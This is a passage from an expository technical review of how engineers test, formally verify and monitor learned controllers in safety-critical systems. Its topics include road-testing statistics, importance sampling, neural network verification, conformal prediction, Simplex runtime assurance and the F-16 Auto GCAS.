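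All these methods need an accurate and sufficiently detailed count of failures. For example, a safety monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes can brake for no reason or fail to brake in an emergency. A log that records only "four errors in 50,000 decisions" doesn't distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously. More detailed logs still can't show what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked. Analysts have to reconstruct that with a simulation, so evidence from real roads can depend partly on a simulator.

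### What an update does to the evidence

All the calculations so far assume that the controller stays the same, but developers update learned controllers often. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse it could make the system. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test miles only if the car ran the same version of the software. It says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

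If RAND's 100 cars received an update every month, each version would accumulate only about 1.8 million miles. About 15,000 cars would have to drive day and night to complete 275 million miles within the month.

Conservative Bayesian inference offers a compromise between keeping all the evidence from an earlier version and discarding it. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues find that version B needs no further miles if engineers are certain it is at least as safe as version A, 19 million if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident, which is more than version A needed.

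This apparent paradox arises because the engineers began with 90% confidence that version A was a hundred times safer than people, but made no such claim about version B. They have only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A. A company that wants to keep using evidence from earlier versions therefore needs a very good argument that each update does no harm. That argument is hard to make for a retrained network, because training on new examples can change behaviour that was already correct.

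A change in driving conditions raises the same problem even if the software doesn't change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. Engineers are 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions are less common. For a target of at most one failure in 1,000 driving scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. The same reduction in testing wouldn't be justified when the car goes from summer into autumn, because conditions get harder. The researchers leave software changes for later work.

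### Choosing which situations to simulate

Simulated miles cost little, and by 2020 Waymo had run more than 10 billion of them, compared with about 20 million miles on real roads. But most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so many companies use *scenario-based testing*, in which they pick situations likely to cause trouble, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

Testing a car on difficult scenarios finds faults quickly but doesn't show how often the car will crash. The probability of failure is the sum, over all scenarios, of the chance of failing in each one multiplied by how often it occurs in traffic. A car that fails 10% of a set of difficult scenarios could therefore be excellent or terrible, depending on how common the ones it fails are. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) also point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based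 Testing* that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car safer. In some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years, so a team could fix hundreds of them and hardly change the failure rate.

*Importance sampling* concentrates on dangerous situations while keeping track of their real frequencies. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulated test. Testers draw N situations from q and estimate the failure probability as

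P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q corrects for the extra dangerous situations. If the test makes something a thousand times more common than it really is, each failure in it counts for a thousandth.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian on one in 100 of those trips. The crash probability is 10⁻⁷ per trip, so it would take about a billion random simulated trips to see 100 crashes. If testers make a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips, 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of stepping out divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/20,000, which is again 10⁻⁷. This test is about as precise as the random one and needs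 50,000 times fewer trips.

That speed-up depends on knowing which kinds of trip are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million ordinary trips, for a reason nobody suspected. The accelerated test includes only 10,000 ordinary trips, so it has a 99% chance of missing this fault. In that case, the true crash rate would be 11 times the estimate, and the testers would have no sign of the error.

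*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. At each step of a run, a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of pace. Its reward is higher when the run ends in a failure and when the disturbances are probable, so the failures it finds tend to be realistic. Engineers used the method early on to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They can fix the failures it finds, but the method doesn't estimate how often failures occur, and failures may exist even if the search finds none.

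Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learning opponent with importance weights. Their simulated drivers start from models of normal traffic and learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. Standard reinforcement learning works badly here because almost all of the driving data is irrelevant to safety and obscures the few moments that matter. The researchers therefore removed the irrelevant moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it. The method estimated the crash rate between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

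If the same speed-up applied to deaths, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the speed-up is relative to driving in the same modelled traffic. It shortens the time needed to measure the crash rate in that traffic, but doesn't help discover hazards missing from the model.

### Deploy, abstain or no-go

Engineers can also use simulated tests directly in deciding whether to use a controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for policies trained by reinforcement learning to run industrial processes. The method returns one of three results: deploy the policy, don't deploy it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge.

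The method first looks for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions in which it fails, including sensor noise, delays and gradual drift in the equipment. Each simulated run gives the policy a score, which is lower if it breaks constraints, produces very bad outcomes or recovers slowly. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A Gaussian process predicts the scores for conditions not yet tried. The next run uses conditions that are likely to occur in service and for which the predicted score is uncertain and close to 0.8. Runs far from the boundary would add little, because the policy would clearly pass or fail.

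A small neural network then uses the results to predict how often the policy will fail in service. Jang and colleagues compared such predictions with fresh simulations for 500 other policies and used the errors to set a safety margin. The method recommends deployment if the predicted failure probability plus the margin is at most 5%, recommends against it if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains. If the new policy comes from the same population as the 500, the chance that the method will approve an unsafe policy is at most 10%.

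The researchers tested the method on a simulated paper mill, where the controller must keep the paper's weight and moisture near their targets, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. The search took 152 simulated runs, while rival methods took 185 to 320. The option to abstain mattered most, and without it 16.4% of approved policies were unsafe.

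These figures are far from those that apply to cars and aircraft, because a policy counts as safe here if it fails in no more than one run in 20. By the failure-free formula, 59 random runs without a failure would show that with 95% confidence, so the search probably helps most with policies close to the limit. Jang and colleagues say that the method shouldn't replace certification in aviation or medicine. Abstaining is still useful elsewhere, because it gives engineers a safe response to weak evidence and removes some of the pressure to decide too early.

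The results also depended heavily on the assumed conditions. When actual conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator can be wrong about how often a situation occurs or about what happens in it. In the pedestrian example, if people really step out on one trip in 20,000, the estimated crash rate is five times too low. If the simulated brakes grip better than real ones on a wet road, some crashes will look like near misses. More simulated runs make the estimate more precise but don't reduce either error.

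In adaptive stress testing, a simulator error can produce failures that couldn't really happen. This wastes time but does little harm, since engineers can try to reproduce each failure on a test track. Real failures that the simulator can't produce are more dangerous, because no search will find them. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by using a real car, whose brakes and tyres behave as they do on the road, though the traffic around it was still simulated.

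Engineers usually validate a simulator by comparing it with recordings. Jang and colleagues checked that their simulated paper mill matched production data they had set aside, including the spread of each variable, how it changed over time and how the process responded to a sudden change in a setting. For cars, engineers can drive the same manoeuvre on a track and in simulation and compare the paths. Such comparisons mostly cover ordinary operation, for which there are plenty of data, while the safety estimate depends on rare situations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that there is still no rigorous way to calculate how a simulator's measured realism affects the risk estimate. They propose directly measuring how closely risk estimates from simulated and real tests match.

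The failure-free formula applies to the simulator too. To show that it misses a real crash in fewer than one run in a million, engineers would need to compare about 3 million random runs with reality and find no missed crashes. That requires much of the real-world testing that simulation was supposed to avoid.

They can do much better by concentrating on one dangerous situation at a time. In the pedestrian example, if 3,000 track tests with a dummy all agreed with the simulator, they would show that it misses a crash in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters. Since a pedestrian steps out on only one trip in 100,000, the simulator would miss fewer than 10⁻⁸ crashes per trip, a tenth of the estimated crash rate. This is probably the best argument for simulation, because a feasible number of real tests can support a claim about a very rare event. This approach requires a full list of the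 dangerous situations and good estimates of how often each occurs, both drawn from real traffic.

That is one reason why road tests remain necessary. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposed ways of shortening them. It starts from an example in ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one every 2 million miles, the failure-free formula would require a test of 6 million miles. For higher levels of automation, the same approach would require distances that nobody could drive. The review found that every proposed shortcut had a gap in its argument or another serious weakness, and that none could fully replace road testing. Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter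 tests, funded the work.

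## What can be proved about a learned controller, and on what assumptions?

No feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, so engineers also try to prove that certain failures can't happen. Such a proof covers rare situations as well as common ones, but only while its assumptions hold.

The four main methods are Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, reachability analysis and neural network verification. A complete proof often combines several of them.

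### Lyapunov functions

A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom because friction keeps draining its energy. Lyapunov functions extend this idea to systems that have no obvious energy. To prove that a closed loop returns to a target state, taken here as 0, engineers look for a function V that meets three conditions:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k) ≤ −α(‖x_k‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the target, and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with distance. V has to fall at every step, by more when the state is further away, so the state can't get stuck away from the target. Any V that meets these conditions is enough, without calculating the machine's path.

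Disturbances add a term to the last condition:

V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k) ≤ −α(‖x_k‖) + σ(‖w_k‖)

where σ grows with the size of the disturbance w. Far from the target, α outweighs σ and V still falls. Close to it, a disturbance can push V back up, so the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the largest disturbance. Control theorists call this *input-to-state stability*. Schoellig and colleagues count errors in a learned model as part of w, which lets engineers apply the theorem to a plant they know only approximately.

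For most nonlinear plants, the conditions hold only in some region around the target. The proof then covers starting states for which V is below some level c, provided all such states lie inside the region. A system that starts anywhere else might leave the region before it settles.

### Barrier functions

A stable system can still hit something on its way to the target. Checking that it is safe now isn't enough either. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by only 5 metres per second every second.

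A *barrier function*, b, measures the remaining margin, and the safe set consists of all states with b(x) ≥ 0. For the car, b could be d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. This is the distance that would be left after braking to a stop, and for the car above it is −20 metres. The condition on the controller is

b(x_{k+1}) − b(x_k) ≥ −γ·b(x_k), with γ between 0 and 1

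or equivalently b(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(x_k). With γ = 0.1, each step can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the margin can shrink but never becomes negative. A state that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called *forward invariance*. The safe set also has to lie within the real constraints, or staying in it proves nothing useful.

Engineers can also enforce this condition during operation by altering unsafe commands, but a proof about the controller itself must show that its commands satisfy the condition without being altered. Finding a suitable b is hard for nonlinear plants, and the ones engineers find usually cover only some of the safe states.

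### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates where the system could go. It starts from a set R_0 of possible starting states and finds a set that contains every possible next state:

R_{k+1} ⊇ { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_k, w in W }

where W is the set of disturbances the engineers allow for. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. If R_{k+1} also fits inside R_k, the system can never leave R_k, and the result holds for all time.

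The exact sets have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. Each box includes some states the system can't reach, and this excess can build up from step to step until a box overlaps the unsafe region. The analysis then fails to prove that the controller is safe, even though it may be.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which no command can keep the system out of them. The remaining states come close to the largest possible safe set, but the usual method computes them on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need a trillion, and the twelve in a typical full model of a drone need 10²⁴.

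### Neural network verification

If the controller is a neural network, these methods all require knowing what commands it can give. *Neural network verification* proves statements of the form

if x is in X, then π(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. X usually contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all.

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose engineers want to prove that a network with two of them, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never outputs more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose. But only one neuron can have a positive output at a time. Treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases gives y ≤ 1 in both, which proves the claim.

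Leading verifiers generally calculate quick bounds for the whole network and, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

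The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained a prototype set of 45 networks to replace a very large lookup table of advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the encounter with the other aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property to check was that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

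Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to check such properties in *Reluplex* (2017). Their program searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If none exists, the property holds for every input in X. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Reluplex works on these equations and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations, splitting a neuron into cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, meaning that a "proved" answer is always correct and that the program always reaches an answer if it runs long enough.

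Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Some properties took seconds, others days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same problems are now routine. Three competing programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

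These results concern the advice at a single moment. To prove that two aircraft will avoid each other over a series of advisories, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft fly.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on some of the tests.

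| Test | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | Lyapunov condition in part of the state space | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Constraints and forward invariance over the whole state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Acceptable advice in stated encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear rule | 59 | 1 | 0 |
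| Photo recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Label stays the same under tiny pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The first two tests in the table are closest to a proof about a closed loop, and they use the smallest networks, with at most six inputs. For the largest networks, the verifier checks a much weaker property, which is that the network still labels a given photograph correctly after small changes to its pixels. The result does not cover a photograph taken a metre further down the road. The robot policies with billions of parameters are far larger than any network in the competition.

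Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include one such network, which recognised 83.5% of a set of small photographs. The winning program could prove for only 66.0% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay correct when each pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. A version trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels recognised 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%.

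### A complete proof for a small system

In a small example, an engineer can carry out the whole proof by hand. The plant is

x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k + w_k, with |w_k| ≤ 0.05

and the state has to stay between −1 and 1. The controller is a neural network that roughly follows the rule u = −0.5x. Suppose a verifier has proved that

|π(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1 whenever |x| ≤ 1

so the network's command never differs from the rule by more than 0.1. The taxiing test in the table checks a property of the same form. If e is the difference, π(x) + 0.5x, the closed loop becomes

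x_{k+1} = 0.4x_k + e_k + w_k

and therefore

|x_{k+1}| ≤ 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55

The new state is still within the range where the verified bound holds, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the state never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

The same numbers also satisfy the other conditions. With the barrier function b = 1 − |x|, the margin after one step is at least 0.45 + 0.4b, which exceeds the 0.4b required when γ = 0.6. In a reachability calculation, the bound on |x| shrinks from 1 to 0.55, 0.37 and 0.30 over the first three steps and approaches 0.25. If V = |x|, then V increases by at most 0.15 − 0.6|x| per step, so it falls whenever |x| is above 0.25.

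The proof would work for disturbances of up to 0.5, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1. If |w| can reach 0.6, the proof fails, because x = 1, e = 0.1 and w = 0.6 give a next state of 1.1. Nobody has verified the network at that state, so its next command could be anything. The controller might still be safe without the proof, because the network's actual error at x = 1 could be well below 0.1.

The result also depends heavily on which property the verifier proves. Suppose it had shown only that |π(x)| ≤ 0.6, which is also true of this network. The calculation would then allow |x_{k+1}| to reach 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.55. This weaker bound leaves out the fact that the network pushes the state back towards zero, so the calculation must also cover networks that push the state away from zero.

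### What the probability refers to

The limit of 0.05 on the disturbance has to come from somewhere. If engineers learned the plant model from data, a Gaussian process can supply a band around its prediction:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x in the region, with probability at least 1 − δ

where f is the true behaviour, μ the prediction and σ its standard deviation. The engineers then prove safety for every plant that fits inside the band.

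In the usual version of the theorem, δ = 0.05 means at most a 5% chance that the noisy measurements give a band that misses the plant's true behaviour somewhere, not a 5% chance of failure per trip. If 100 teams each took their own measurements of the same plant, on average no more than five would get such a band. If the other assumptions hold, every team whose band contains the true behaviour has a controller that is safe on every trip, but a team whose band misses it could have one that fails every day. The 5% limit is valid only if the kernel is also right.

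*Conformal prediction* bounds a model's error without needing a kernel. Engineers measure the model's prediction errors on data it wasn't trained on and sort them by size. If they have 99 errors, the next one has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. The errors can follow any distribution, but they have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Errors measured in a control loop usually aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before and the wind or load may change.

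The 90% applies to a single new prediction. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second will therefore average about ten errors outside the band every second. Engineers can ask for a higher probability, but a band that misses once in a million predictions requires at least 999,999 recorded errors. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and the chance of any miss has to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Dividing that chance equally among the hour's 36,000 decisions leaves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each, which would require about 36 trillion recorded errors. Conformal prediction is therefore limited by the same shortage of data as ordinary testing.

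### A drone in the wind

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier function with conformal prediction. The method starts with a simple model of a drone, and a neural network learns the difference between the model and reality, including the effect of wind, as the drone flies. Conformal prediction puts a band around the network's estimate, giving more weight to recent data because conditions change. The controller then chooses commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance in the band.

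In simulation, the researchers set the band's probability at only 60%, because a wider band made the controller too cautious at the start. The simulated robot never came closer to an obstacle than allowed. An adaptive controller tested for comparison, even after careful tuning, was too close 42.5% of the time when the disturbance varied over time. A band that may miss 40% of the time can't explain why the first controller never let the robot get too close, so much of the safety must have come from other margins in the design.

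Pan and colleagues also flew a real 38-gram drone past two obstacles in a fan-driven wind of 7.6 metres per second, with the probability set at 90%. The drone was required to stay at least 1 metre from each obstacle's centre. With different versions of their controller, it was too close for between 0.38% and 1.43% of the flight time, and with the worst version it came about 12 centimetres too close. With rival adaptive controllers, it was too close for about 53% of the time. A conventional robust controller did better than all of these, at 0.06%, but it flew the drone further from the obstacles.

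The paper describes this as safety "with a probability bound", but the bound is on the probability that the band contains the true disturbance at a given moment. For a flight to be safe, the band must be right, or its errors harmless, at every moment. The real drone also used an approximate band. The paper's strict theorem gives a wider band and requires known limits on how sharply the disturbance and the path can change. In the simulation with one obstacle and a varying disturbance, the strict version stayed 2.62 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 metres for the conventional robust controller and 0.36 metres for the approximate version. The strict version, which has the strongest guarantee, was therefore less useful than the conventional controller it was meant to improve on.

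### A robot arm on a grid

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of reachability analysis to robot arms that have learned a movement from human demonstrations. The method divides the possible positions and velocities of the robot's hand into cells. For each cell and each acceleration, a program calculates all the cells the hand could reach, allowing for a bounded disturbance. It then finds the "winning" cells, from which some sequence of commands is certain to reach the goal without a collision. The robot follows the learned movement while that keeps it in winning cells and otherwise uses a command from the precomputed table. The proof doesn't depend on the learned movement, so any learning method can be used to produce it.

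In 300 simulated trials, the arm reached its goal 95.67% of the time and never collided. A rival method based on Lyapunov and barrier functions succeeded in 65.67% of trials and collided in 18%. The researchers had relaxed that method's safety constraints so that it could always find a command. They also ran their own method on a real Franka FR3 arm, which recovered when pushed by hand and avoided a moving virtual obstacle.

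The researchers list the assumptions behind their guarantee. The grid has to include every movement the hand could make, and its safe and goal regions have to represent the real ones correctly. The arm's actual acceleration has to match the command to within the assumed disturbance, and the map of obstacles has to match the room. The safety margin has to cover the size of the hand and its tool.

Thirteen of the 300 simulated trials failed, mostly because the arm ran out of time or reached the limits of its joints. The grid describes only the hand, so a command that looks feasible on the grid may need an elbow angle the arm can't reach. Adding the joints would fix this in principle, but each of the arm's seven joints would add a position and a velocity to the grid.

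### When the plant model is wrong

Some errors in the plant model do little harm. In the small example, suppose the true plant multiplies the state by a instead of 0.9. The proof needs |a − 0.5| + 0.15 ≤ 1, so it still works if a is as high as 1.35. But if each command takes effect one step late, the calculation gives 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.55, which exceeds 1, and the proof fails. No value of a can represent the delay, because the equation has no term for it. The adaptive controller in Rohrs's example failed for the same reason.

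A correct proof about a learned model may not hold for the machine the model represents. In the drone stability test, the plant is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof about that network extends to a real drone only if someone also puts a bound on the difference between the two. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to make a learned model stable by construction, for example by allowing only linear models whose disturbances die away. Such a model will be stable even if the machine it represents isn't.

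### Cameras and missing specifications

A verifier needs a precise description of X and Y. For ACAS Xu, X is a range of distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, X might have to be every image that shows a child in the road, and nobody can write that as inequalities on pixels. *Science of Safe AI* says that formal verification often can't handle properties like this, which have no mathematical formula.

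One way around this is to add a model of the camera. In the competition's taxiing test, a second network generates an image of the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Joining this network to the controller makes a single network with four inputs, and a verifier can check every combination of inputs within their ranges. The result covers only the images the generator can produce, and two numbers can't represent much of the variety in real surroundings.

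Engineers can also leave the camera out of the proof and assume that the perception network's position estimate is never wrong by more than, say, half a metre. The rest of the proof is then conventional, but it doesn't show that the error stays within that limit, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain mistakes. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from the program that came fourth, 58 from another and one from the winner. Some of the tests have hidden counterexamples or answers that the organisers knew in advance, to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds. A verifier's result may therefore not hold for the real network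 when the output lies very close to a limit.

AI systems now help with both the certificates and the checking. In the drone stability test, the Lyapunov function is a neural network trained together with the controller, and in the safety certificate tests, a trained network serves a similar purpose to a barrier function. Using trained networks needn't weaken the proof, as long as a reliable program checks the conditions that V or b must satisfy. The 12 disproved drone properties and six disproved safety certificates show why the check is necessary.

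An AI-written verifier needs more care, because a mistake in it could invalidate every proof it produces. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second out of 13 programs, settled 3,108 questions in the main track and had no answers marked incorrect. That is impressive, but a competition result is a test result and can't show that the program is free of errors. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to output its proof in a form that another program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the second program, which can be much simpler.

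### Are the assumptions easier to check?

Defenders of formal methods accept that every proof rests on assumptions, but they argue that a proof replaces a vague doubt about a network with a short list of statements that engineers can check one by one. In the small example, the network is safe if the plant equation is right and |w| stays below 0.5. After every step, a computer can calculate w as x_{k+1} − 0.9x_k − u_k and record it.

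This helps when developers retrain the network. Test miles from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, but measurements of the plant remain useful because the wind and the motor haven't changed. Engineers have to rerun the verifier on the new network, which takes minutes at most for one the size of ACAS Xu. They also have to check that the old measurements cover all the states the new controller may visit.

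However, counting measurements can't show that w exceeds 0.5 only very rarely. At ten steps a second, 83 hours of operation give about 3 million values of w. If none exceeds 0.5, and if they are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million do. That would still allow a breach every 28 hours on average. Testing the whole system for 83 hours without a failure would give the same limit on its failure rate.

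The proof therefore helps most when engineers have a better argument for its assumption than counting. If the largest recorded disturbance is 0.04, a disturbance would have to be more than 12 times as large to exceed the assumed limit. Physics may rule that out, for instance if the disturbance comes from a motor that can't push harder than 0.3. Nobody has a comparable argument for a camera, where the assumption is that a set of generated images includes everything the camera will ever see.

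## Can a monitor and a backup controller make an unproven controller safe to use?

Engineers can run a learned controller without first proving it safe by having simpler, trusted software monitor it and take over when necessary, an approach called *runtime assurance*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a complement to careful design, testing and verification, because none of these can guarantee that a system will behave only in ways its engineers anticipated.

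### How the monitor works

At each step, the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict where that command would take the machine, allowing for disturbances, and checks whether the backup controller could still keep it safe from there. If so, the learned controller's command goes through; otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

The *recovery region* is the set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine within its limits. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that this region is smaller than the set of safe states, because a car that hasn't hit anything may already be unable to stop in time. A machine that starts in the recovery region stays there, because at every step either the monitor has checked the learned command or the backup is in charge. This holds even if the learned controller's commands are random, provided the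 plant model, the measured state and the backup are all correct.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the backup is full braking. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the monitor triggers them and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. At speed v, the car needs a distance of

d = 0.3v + v²/(2 × 6)

which is 6 + 33.3, or about 39 metres. The monitor can leave the learned controller in charge until the obstacle is 39 metres away, and then has to brake.

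If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 6 + 66.7, or about 73 metres, to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road will act 33 metres too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, with half of its original kinetic energy. Engineers could set the monitor for a wet road at all times, but it would then interrupt a controller that was braking gently and safely for a red light. They could also estimate the road's grip as the car drives, but the car's safety would depend on that estimate.

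### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Runtime assurance dates from the 1990s, when researchers developed the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update software on systems in operation. The architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. They certify the monitor and the safe controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes.

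In the traditional version, once the backup takes over, it stays in control for good. This suits a laboratory test, but a delivery robot would spend the rest of the day in its most cautious mode after one alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that returns control to a neural controller when that is safe and retrains the controller while the system is running.

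It can also be hard to prove that the backup works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow the learned controller's next command. If a simulation shows that the sequence would end safely, the system stores it and lets the learned controller's command through. Otherwise, it follows the sequence it stored earlier. The backup can be a neural network too, because the system never relies on a sequence it hasn't checked. In a simulated case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

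ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the pattern into a practice for aviation, F3269. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally. The practice calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and surrounds it with a safety monitor, a component that checks the monitor's input data, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The aim is to develop these surrounding parts most rigorously, since they are simple enough for conventional methods, so that the complex function doesn't have to meet the same standard. This would avoid many of the problems with traceability and coverage in neural networks, provided that the surrounding parts can prevent every dangerous outcome.

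### A precedent without learning

The best-known system of this kind monitors a human pilot and contains no learned parts. US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, since 2014. It is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen if they black out during a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target.

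The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and continually predicts the aircraft's path. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It waits until the last instant, and the pilot can override it. Popular Science describes two cases in Nevada in which the pilots had blacked out. The system acted about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

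By December 2026, Auto GCAS had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the total. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

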